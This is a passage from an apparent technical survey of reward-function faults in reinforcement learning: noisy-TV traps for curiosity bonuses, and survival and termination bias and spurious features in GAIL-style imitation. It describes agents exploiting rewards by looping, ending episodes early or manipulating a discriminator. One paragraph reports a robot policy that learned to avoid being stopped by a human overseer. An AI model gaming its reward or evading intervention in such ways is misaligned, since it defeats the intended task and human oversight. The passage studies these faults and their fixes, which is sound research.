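However, an agent that dances for long enough gives the predictor thousands of such pictures to train on, and the bonus should then fade. The dance might continue because the program divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary, so a small bonus could still matter once all the others have become smaller. In that case the bonus would be working as defined. Alternatively, the predictor might never fit these pictures well, however many it trains on, which would be a fault in the estimator and would make the dance an exploit. Training the predictor for longer on recorded skull scenes would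 help distinguish the two explanations.

### Noise that never repeats

Random network distillation stops rewarding observations only once they resemble earlier ones. An 84-by-84 screen of black and white static has 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible frames, so an agent will practically never see the same one twice. The bonus fades only if the predictor network learns to match the target network on static in general.

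Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed that noise can still disrupt exploration with random network distillation. In their grid of rooms, the method explored well without noise but poorly when one useless action scrambled about half of the agent's view. It was also vulnerable in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when an extra action showed random photographs.

Jarrett and colleagues found that the type of noise matters. In their small maze, random network distillation coped with randomly moving blocks that had trapped BYOL-Explore. The blocks could only be in a few places, so pictures of them soon became familiar. Random network distillation did worse when random pixels covered a quarter of all frames, and it did very badly when the agent could produce the pixels by doing nothing.

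Bhaskara and Wang isolated the cause by giving the same bonus two different inputs. Their agent moved around a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent spent 52.8% of its last 5,000 steps in the left half when the bonus depended on its row and column, but 1.3% when the bonus depended on the pixels.

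This trap is a fault in the objective. Even if the program counted exactly how often the agent had seen each picture, without using networks, and gave a bonus of 1/√N for the Nth sighting, every new frame of static would still get the full bonus of 1. The static really is unfamiliar, so a better measure of unfamiliarity would not help. OpenAI's statement is reasonable for randomness with few outcomes, such as a repeated action at the boundary between two rooms, but too strong for noise in general.

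Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, tried to repair the method by rewarding unfamiliar errors instead of large ones. Their system stores the differences between predictions and outcomes, and another network uses this memory to try to reconstruct each new difference. The bonus is the reconstruction error, so a familiar kind of mistake should earn little. They tested it in a 3D maze where the agent had to find a red box and could "watch TV" at any time, which filled its view with white noise.

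The memory raised the return of random network distillation by about 25%, to 0.9. An agent with no bonus scored 0.85, and every other bonus tested did worse. Even with the memory, white noise produced a higher bonus than walls or the red box.

### Ensembles that disagree

Another approach trains several networks to predict the next observation, each from different random starting weights, and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. This bonus is called ensemble disagreement. When outcomes are random, all the networks should eventually predict the average, so their predictions will match and the bonus will disappear, even though the predictions are still wrong.

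Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that ensembles resisted the scrambled view in the grid of rooms. The ensembles failed with random photographs in the two video games, and did considerably worse in Super Mario Bros. when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers suggest that the estimate of epistemic error breaks down when the trap contains many new images. One likely reason is that a random image becomes part of the input for the next prediction. No network in the ensemble has seen that input before, so each may respond to it differently.

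The estimator is at fault here, since fully trained networks would agree about noise. Ensembles can also err in the other direction. Jarrett and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge on the same outputs too early, which would remove the bonus from places the agent has yet to learn about.

### Subtracting the predicted variance

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a repair that needs only one network. Their aleatoric mapping agents predict both the next observation and how far it is likely to deviate from that prediction. The bonus is

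r = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η·Σσ̂²

where s′ is the next observation, μ̂ the predicted average and σ̂² the predicted variance of each pixel, summed over all pixels. The setting η determines how much of the predicted variance to subtract. For each pixel, training minimises

(s′ − μ̂)²/σ̂² + λ·log σ̂²

Predicting a high variance makes the first term smaller but the second larger, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose a pixel is pure noise with variance V, and the network already predicts its average. The loss is then lowest at σ̂² = V/λ, and the average bonus is V·(1 − η/λ). This bonus is zero when η and λ are both 1, positive when η is smaller than λ, and negative when η is larger.

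The researchers tried several settings and measured the greatest distance reached in Super Mario Bros. and the number of new places visited in the grid. The table lists these results and adds the value of 1 − η/λ for each setting.

| Environment | η | λ | Share of noise still paid (1 − η/λ) | Result without noise action | Result with noise action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
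| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |
| Grid | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |
| Grid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| Grid | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
| Grid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| Grid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |

In Mario the formula works well. The noise action reduced the distance only for the two settings at which noise still earned a bonus. But the setting that did best in the clean game, at 1,092, did worst with the noise, so tuning the method on the clean game would have selected the setting most vulnerable to noise.

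In the grid, the agent got stuck even with both settings at 1, where noise should earn no bonus. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the grid's sparse observations make the network tend not to predict variance, so λ has to be low. They also replaced negative bonuses with zero there, which may have contributed. The agent was rewarded when noise happened to be more surprising than predicted, but not penalized when it was less surprising.

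With suitable settings, the method did much better than all four alternatives when the photographs were available. It also avoided the trap in Bank Heist, although one version learned to rob no banks, so the police never chased it and its episodes became extremely long. Four of the five runs explored the maze well, and the fifth stopped exploring.

The method still depends on the network attributing errors to the right cause. If the network has not yet learned to predict something learnable, it may attribute the error to variance, and the bonus then disappears too soon. The researchers also warn that variance predictions become less reliable in unfamiliar states, where an exploring agent most needs them.

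### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber proposed learning-progress rewards in 1991. They reward a fall in prediction error, so an agent gets nothing where its predictor isn't improving, and they don't require an estimate of the noise. Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to use at scale.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* presents a cheaper version called learning progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and the program records the logarithm of its mean squared error. A second network, the error model, learns what this logarithm was, on average, for the predictor's previous version. The bonus is the expected old value minus the current one:

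r = g(o,a) − log MSE(o,a,o′)

Here o is the observation, a the action, o′ the next observation and g the error model. If an update halves the error, the bonus is ln 2, or 0.69, whether the error fell from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. For a pixel of pure static, the squared error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero.

The paper also relates the bonus to information gain, which measures how much new data changes the probability distribution over the predictor's parameters. Assuming independent Gaussian noise, it proves that the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that each is zero when the other is. The paper calls the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof doesn't establish this, because a lower bound does not guarantee that a more informative experience earns a larger bonus.

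The researchers compared seven bonuses in MountainCar, a simple simulation in which a car has a position and a velocity. They gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and returned random numbers in place of both. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and measured how many bins each agent reached, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
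|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT (distance from earlier states) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME (another distance-based bonus) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

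Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over the ensemble is uncertain. With noise, its coverage had a spread of 14.6 percentage points between runs, more than twice the 6-point gap between the two averages. Without noise, four other bonuses did better than learning progress. Using the noise control also stopped the car, so even an agent that used it by accident lost time for exploring. The comparison includes no agent without a bonus, so it can't show how much of each drop came from this lost time.

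The result for aleatoric mapping agents is also hard to interpret, because they covered only a third of the bins even when there was no noise. This suggests that the method or its settings did not suit the task.

Other experiments in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* support the method. On the pairs of handwritten digits described earlier, its bonus fell to zero for both predictable and random pairs after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent needed about 400 steps, and until then its bonus differed between the two kinds of pair. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the learning-progress agent reached 1,434 of them when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when idling produced random photographs. It had the best result in both conditions, but EDT did slightly better than it when there was no noise.

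### Where learning progress lost to noise

Bhaskara and Wang tested an older, simpler form of learning progress in their half-random grid. This measure compares the predictor's error on a transition just before and after one training step on that transition. After 35,000 steps, the predictor's average error in the learnable half was 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

Bhaskara and Wang blame the signal, which rests on a single sample and varies greatly. The signal may also have a systematic error, because the method tests the predictor on the picture it has just been trained on. Training on a random picture tends to reduce the error for that picture, even though it won't help with the next one. Learning progress monitoring scores the predictor on new transitions before training on them, so it should avoid this problem, but they did not test it.

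Their own method, Curiosity-Critic, starts from the predictor's total error over every transition the agent has visited. Rewarding each fall in that total directly would mean re-evaluating the whole history at every step. Added up over a training run without discounting, however, most of the terms cancel. What remains for each visit is the error at that time minus the error on the same transition at the end of training:

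r = e(now) − e(end of training)

The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so another network estimates it. Bhaskara and Wang call this network a critic, although it estimates noise rather than empowerment. It learns from the error left after each training step, averaging over many visits and similar cells. If it underestimates the error for a noisy cell, the agent keeps returning for the bonus, and the extra data raises the estimate.

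| Bonus | Final error in learnable half | Share of late steps spent there |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Random network distillation, from position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, from pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
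| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

Curiosity-Critic came closest to the version that knew the true noise level. The visit-count agent had high error even though it spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random agent did. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this error to time spent among the noisy cells, but something besides attraction to noise must affect the final error, perhaps the order in which the agent visits cells. The share of steps spent in the learnable half is therefore a better measure than final error of whether noise trapped an agent.

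The grid is also an easy test for the critic, which only has to learn that half the columns are noisy. Its estimate for those columns was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. Its estimate for the learnable half also rose at first, because the predictor's errors there were still large. The critic cannot immediately distinguish noise from something the predictor hasn't learned yet, and this could matter more in environments where learning is slow.

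### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues took a different approach, called Curiosity in Hindsight. They illustrate it with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five. That fully explains the loss, and there is nothing more to learn about the game.

Their system has a network that looks at a transition after it has happened and produces a vector z, which should contain only what was unpredictable. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the earlier state, the action and z. The bonus is

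r = (1/λ)·(reconstruction error) + I

where λ is a weight, different from the λ above, and I measures how much z reveals about the earlier state and action. Without this term, z could simply be a copy of the outcome. Every reconstruction would be perfect, and the agent would have no reason to explore.

At the screen with 32 images, z can be a random number from 1 to 32. When the agent presses the button, z determines which image appears, and when the agent steps along the corridor, z has no effect. Because z is independent of where the agent was and what it did, yet makes the outcome fully predictable, a trained system gives no bonus for the screen. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus vanishes everywhere the agent goes once training reaches the optimum, provided the networks can represent the environment.

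They added this method to BYOL-Explore. In the small maze, the new agent explored as well when it could trigger random pixels on demand as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, it discovered most of the rooms, whereas the original agent made almost no progress. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. The new agent also improved on the original in most of the ten hardest exploration games on Atari, but the researchers ran each game only once.

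The weak point is the estimate of I. It comes from a network that picks the right z from a batch of K candidates, and the estimate can never exceed log K. If z contains more information than that about the state and action, the penalty is too small, and the agent may get too little reward for things it could still learn.

### New quantities and better estimates

Random network distillation rewards the agent for unfamiliarity instead of unpredictability. This solved the problem of the repeated action at a room boundary, but endless static is both unpredictable and unfamiliar, so it still earns a bonus. Le and colleagues' system uses a memory to reward unfamiliar kinds of error instead. The bonus for white noise should then fade, but white noise still earned the highest bonus, which suggests a fault in the estimator.

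The other methods all try to reward the agent according to how much the predictor can still learn. A perfect measure of that would be zero for noise, so noise fooled these methods because of faults in their estimates: ensembles that had not converged, a variance estimate that depended on its settings, and a comparison based on one sample. Learning progress monitoring and Curiosity-Critic mainly improve on the one-step method's estimate by averaging over more experience. Better training could in principle remove these faults, but none of the experiments shows how much would be enough in a large environment.

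Even with a perfect estimate of learning progress, the objective itself would still be flawed. A television that showed a new, learnable pattern every day would keep generating reward for as long as the patterns lasted, whether or not they were useful. If the predictor forgot old patterns while learning new ones, the agent could even earn reward twice for learning the same pattern.

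## Imitators paid for staying alive or for ending early

Adversarial imitation rewards an agent when a discriminator, trained partly on recordings of an expert, classifies the agent's actions as the expert's. One common formula for this reward is positive at every step, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while another is negative at every step, which encourages it to end the episode early. Either incentive can affect the agent's behavior more than the incentive to resemble the expert.

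### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard method, GAIL for short. For each state s and action a, the discriminator outputs D(s,a), the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s,a))]

so D rises towards 1 on the expert's pairs and falls towards 0 on the agent's. The policy trains on the reward

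r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a))

and the two updates alternate. (Ho and Ermon write D for the opposite probability, so their formulas look different.)

The best possible discriminator outputs ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the shares of time that the expert and the agent spend on a state–action pair. Ho and Ermon show that their method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ_E and ρ_π, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. At the intended equilibrium, the agent visits every pair as often as the expert does, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

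Researchers also use the formulas log D and log D − log(1 − D). The second comes from a 2017 method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The table lists the reward each formula gives, in nats.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

All three rewards are higher for expert-like behaviour. According to *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), maximising any of them brings the agent's behaviour closer to the expert's if every episode has the same length, though each uses a different measure of distance. But many tasks have episodes of varying length. A walking robot's episode usually ends when the robot falls, and a navigation task ends when the agent reaches the goal.

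### Why the sign matters

A program normally adds up rewards until the episode ends, which is equivalent to giving zero reward for every step after that. Whatever the discriminator has learned, −log(1 − D) is positive, so an agent always gains by continuing, while log D is negative, so an agent always gains by stopping. The sign would be harmless if all episodes had the same length, because adding a constant to the reward at every step would then change every policy's total by the same amount.

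Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these two effects survival bias and termination bias. They illustrate survival bias with an ideal discriminator, which pays R whenever the agent takes the expert's action and nothing otherwise. Suppose the expert reaches the goal in ten steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that copies the expert perfectly earns

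R·(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.6R

An agent that moves back and forth between the first two states for ever takes the expert's action on every other step, and earns

R/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50R

The imitator can earn even more, about 54R, by following the expert for nine steps and then looping just before the goal. Jena and colleagues show that this policy beats perfect imitation at any discount factor above about 0.618, however long the path. Orsini and colleagues found that discount factors from 0.97 to 0.99, far above that threshold, worked well on all their tasks.

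Survival bias is an objective fault, since the discriminator in this example makes no mistakes and the agent still never reaches the goal.

In practice the discriminator changes as the policy does. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) accounts for this in a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both policies' steps, so a fully trained discriminator gives it D = 1/2, which yields a reward of 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, so it gets D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The move back gets no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the policy with the loop earns 2.44 and the expert's path earns 1.78.

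Training the reward model against the policy hardly helps here, though it can correct other exploits. As the agent loops more, finishing becomes rarer in its data, so the discriminator associates finishing more strongly with the expert and the reward for it rises. With n loops per episode, that reward is ln(n + 2). Another loop remains worthwhile until the reward for finishing reaches about 34.5, which would take around 10¹⁵ loops. Programs usually cap the reward to keep training stable, and with any cap below 34.5, another loop would always be worthwhile. The discriminator also cannot penalize the move back, because the reward is never negative.

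The other formula, log D, gives a negative reward at every step, even to a perfect imitator. At D = 0.5, ten steps give a total discounted reward of −6.6 nats. Ending the episode immediately gives −4.6, even if the discriminator sees only a 1% chance that the final action was the expert's. An agent that can end the episode by driving into a wall therefore has a reason to do so.

### Scoring well without an expert

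Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could perform when the only useful thing about its reward was that it was positive. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. They replaced the trained discriminator with one fixed at D = 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for every step and no information about the expert. The agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score.

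This also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But behavioural cloning is easy to beat on Hopper. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, behavioural cloning from four sparsely sampled demonstrations scored only 51, compared with 3,614 for GAIL and 3,571 for the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the same always-positive reward on two tasks with a simulated Kuka robot arm. The arm had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. The agent was given 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality, but it completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

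Orsini and colleagues provide evidence from a much larger study, which trained more than 500,000 agents with varying settings. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. Four of these tasks involved walking or hopping robots, and in the fifth a robotic hand had to avoid dropping a pen. On these five tasks, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst. Orsini and colleagues concluded that the advantage of −log(1 − D) came largely from the bias in the reward and not from actual imitation.

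### A learned reward after the end

The repair in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* replaces the implicit zero after the end of an episode with a learned reward. Each finished episode, whether the expert's or the agent's, continues into an extra "absorbing" state that leads only to itself. An added entry in the observation marks this state with a 1, and all the other entries are 0. The discriminator trains on it like any other state, so the last real step at time T now has the return

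R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T)·r(absorbing)

where the sum runs over all later steps t.

If the agent matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 both before and after the episode ends. Every step then gives a reward of 0.69 forever, so a longer episode has no advantage. If the agent loops, it enters the absorbing state less often than the expert does, so the discriminator associates that state with the expert and reaching it gives a high reward. If the agent falls over early, it spends more time in the absorbing state than the expert does, and the reward there drops.

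With this change, the Kuka arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that the change also removed the advantage of −log(1 − D) on tasks with varying lengths. The AIRL formula then did best wherever the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and log D was only slightly behind. This is the strongest evidence that the reward's sign had caused the earlier ranking, because only the treatment of episode endings changed.

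### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues proposed a simpler fix, using the AIRL formula, log D − log(1 − D), without an absorbing state. They call this reward neutral because it can be positive or negative. An ideal discriminator then gives a reward of R for an expert action and −R for any other, so looping forever between the first two states returns only about 0.5R, compared with 9.6R for reaching the goal.

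They tested it in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal. In the other three, it can also end the episode by failing. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which it should do only after opening the red one. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

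| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −log(1 − D), D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

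The agent trained with an always-positive reward failed in every environment, and its episodes ran to the time limit. The agent trained with a constant penalty, which carried no information about the expert, solved Empty every time and DistShift in about two thirds of episodes. In GoToDoor, it learned to open the nearest door, which would be red a quarter of the time by chance.

Adding an absorbing state worked badly in GoToDoor because every door leads to the same absorbing state. The discriminator can give a lower reward for opening the wrong door, but this affects only one step, and the same long stream of rewards follows as after the right door. Jena and colleagues used their own version of this method, with a different learning algorithm from the original, so their explanation applies to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* more reliably than their exact figures do.

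The neutral formula had the best results, but its lead over log D was only a few episodes out of 60 in each of the last three tasks. All five tasks also reward finishing quickly, so the results can show that the formula avoids survival bias, but a mild bias towards ending early could have improved them.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already given a reason to expect such a bias. At the start of training, a discriminator can easily distinguish a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is below 0.5 and the neutral reward is mostly negative. The agent may then learn to end episodes early, before it has learned anything about the expert.

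### Eight formulas on six tasks

Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on standard simulated robots. The table gives the scores for five of them, where 1 is the expert's level. All used GAIL with five demonstrations, and each score is the average of five training runs.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
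|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

Wang and Li concluded that the positive formula is good enough for typical control tasks, and that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought. Their choice of tasks could also explain the results. HalfCheetah and Reacher run for a fixed number of steps, and all the formulas did about equally well on them. In the other four tasks, the episode ends if the robot falls, so a reward that favours long episodes helps the agent and one that favours short episodes makes it fail. None of the six resembles the Kuka tasks, where survival bias hurts performance.

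The neutral formula scored close to zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, as expected from the argument about early training. But the learning algorithm also matters. The neutral formula worked very well on BipedalWalker when Wang and Li trained the policy with TD3 instead of PPO.

A positive reward isn't enough for expert-level imitation. The reward e^D is always at least 1, so it should encourage survival at least as strongly as the others, yet agents trained with it failed on Ant and did poorly on Walker2d. Wang and Li suspect that it rewards obviously bad behaviour too highly early in training. To match the expert, agents therefore also needed a reward that distinguished clearly between good and bad steps.

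### The same bias in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have to choose a sign to suit the task. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose new reward formulas and tested 200 of them on a simplified Space Invaders. The winner was

r = 0.5·sigmoid(x)·(tanh(x) + 1), with x = log D − log(1 − D)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Its return on that game was 12.5% higher than GAIL's. On two other simplified Atari games, log D and the neutral formula did poorly, and Chirra and colleagues suggest that their mostly negative rewards led agents to end episodes early. On simulated robots, with every episode fixed at 1,000 steps, the neutral formula did slightly better than GAIL's.

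All three games end when the player fails, so survival bias may have helped the new formula win. But GAIL's reward is never negative either, so the shape of the reward function must matter too. At x = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at x = 0, while the new formula's reward is less than 1% of its value at x = 0.

Robot manipulation needs a reward of the opposite sign, because its episodes often end on success. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that agents with positive learned rewards "stay alive" and never complete such tasks. It caps the reward and subtracts the maximum, so that every step is penalized. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a teacher, uses the neutral formula and notes that this formula measures similarity to the teacher, not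 success at the task.

How a learning algorithm treats the end of an episode can shape a policy even when the ending carries no reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a robot when it was about to go wrong. The researchers set the reward for these interventions to zero but let each one end the episode. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, because stopping cut off its other rewards, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by treating each stop as a break in the recording, so the learning algorithm still counted the value of the state that would have come next.

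*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a related error in how agents that learn to reach goals estimate value. The estimate compares the states that tend to follow an action but does not account for how long the agent will survive, so an agent that touches the goal and then crashes can appear to spend its whole future near the goal. The paper corrects the estimate by including the probability of survival.

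### Separating imitation from survival

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests for this bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, and the demonstrations come from an optimal expert. An algorithm that really imitates the expert should pass both tests.

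Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on tasks where long episodes were good and did worse than random on tasks where long episodes were bad. The third did the reverse. Anyone who tested an implementation on only one kind of task could have concluded that it imitated perfectly.

A high score on a survival task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is sound. On Hopper, a random policy scores about 14, but an agent can reach about 1,000 with a constant reward, which is a more informative baseline. GAIL scores 3,614, far above both, so its discriminator must have contributed something, but the score doesn't show how much the reward's sign helped.

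Better evidence comes from fixed-length tasks, where a constant reward gives every policy the same return. On HalfCheetah, Ho and Ermon's agents scored 4,516 with four demonstrations, slightly above the expert's 4,463. This shows only that the reward led to good behaviour on that task, since a discriminator can also rely on features unrelated to the task, a problem that *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) tries to correct.

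Two of Ho and Ermon's other results are harder to explain. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, so the always-positive formula should have made it loop instead of finishing. But with a single demonstration, their agents finished in about 102 and 77 steps, close to the expert's 99 and 75. Their code may have used a different sign for these tasks, which would fit Freire and colleagues' finding that different implementations of GAIL have opposite biases.

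## Discriminators that judge the wrong features

A discriminator's training favours any feature that separates the expert's recordings from the agent's, even if it is unrelated to the task. For example, if a person recorded the demonstrations in daylight and the robot practises at night, the discriminator can identify the source of every frame by its brightness and ignore what the robot is doing.

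The effect on the policy depends on whether the agent can change the feature. Suppose the discriminator gives bright images a probability of 0.99 and dark ones 0.01. With GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), a robot in a dark room receives 0.01 nats at every step, whether it lifts a block or knocks it off the table, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If it can reach the light switch, it can exploit the discriminator by turning on the light, which raises its reward to 4.61 nats a step. Without access to the switch, it has no way to exploit the blind spot, which then only leaves good behaviour under-rewarded.

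The difference in lighting is real, so even a perfect discriminator would use it, and this is therefore an objective fault. With few demonstrations, a discriminator can also separate the two sources by chance details, such as where the objects lay in each recording. That is an estimator fault, because with enough recordings those details would no longer distinguish the sources.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* explains why the problem grows during training. Early on, the discriminator can identify the agent by its clumsy movements. As the agent improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's, so the discriminator relies more on irrelevant features and the reward gets worse.

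### A hundred memorised starting positions

That study trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert objects. The discriminator received camera images, and people provided 100 demonstrations of each task by remote control. The agent scored one point for every step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode, but this score was used only for evaluation. Ordinary GAIL failed on all four main tasks, even though nobody had added misleading features to the scenes.

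The clearest case is a task in which the arm has to lift a red block while two other blocks lie nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. Its outputs for those demonstrations approached 1, but for 25 new demonstrations they were below 0.5, so it classified the new ones as the agent's. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the agent's training episodes from the same initial positions as the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart. This is strong evidence that memorisation had caused the failure.

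Their repair uses the first ten frames of each episode. The arm has hardly moved by then, so a discriminator that can tell the expert's early frames from the agent's must be using something other than skill. The discriminator maximises

G(all frames) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½]·G(early frames)

where G is the usual GAIL objective. The bracket equals 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. Whenever it can separate the early frames, training pushes it to forget how.

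The table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods also ended an agent's episode early when the discriminator's score stayed high, which kept successful behaviour rare in the agent's data. "Distorted images" means that the program randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the discriminator's input, a common way to reduce memorisation.

| Task | Distorted images | GAIL | GAIL with the repair |
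|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, the repair made a large difference only when combined with distorted images, and distortion alone was not enough. The researchers argue that no general-purpose regularisation could be enough, because the discriminator has to recognise where the red block is but ignore where the other blocks are.

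The repair also worked on an objective fault, in which the expert's gripper had a different colour from the agent's. GAIL's performance fell, while the repaired agent did better than the human demonstrators. But early frames only expose differences present from the start, so they would probably not help with, for example, a shadow that falls across the table only when the arm is raised.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the agent the reward that a perfectly misled discriminator would give: 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. The agent still reached about half of the repaired method's score on the simple lifting task. It could do this because the learning algorithm also trained on the demonstrations, so it could learn that the expert's states were valuable. With the extra blocks, the agent scored less than 5. A moderate score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence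 that a discriminator is judging the agent's behaviour.

### Counting some of the agent's behaviour as success

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, attribute the problem to the labels, because GAIL trains its discriminator to classify everything the agent does as "not expert", even after the agent has learned the task. Xu and Denil propose treating the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and training the discriminator to recognise success.

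Let L₁ be the average loss from labelling a set of data as success, and L₀ the average loss from labelling it as failure. Their discriminator minimises

η·L₁(expert) + max(−β, L₀(agent) − η·L₀(expert))

where η is the assumed share of successes in the agent's data and β is a tolerance, usually zero. L₀(agent) penalises the discriminator for recognising the agent's successes. Subtracting η·L₀(expert) cancels that penalty, because the expert's data show what successes look like.

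Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, and its successes look exactly like the expert's. Successful states are then twice as common in the expert's data, so the best GAIL discriminator gives them D = 2/3, and it can still lower its loss by finding any detail that separates the expert's data from the agent's. With η = 0.5, the new loss is zero when the discriminator gives all successes D = 1 and all failures D = 0. Memorising the demonstrations would make the second term negative, but the maximum cuts it off at zero, so memorising doesn't lower the loss.

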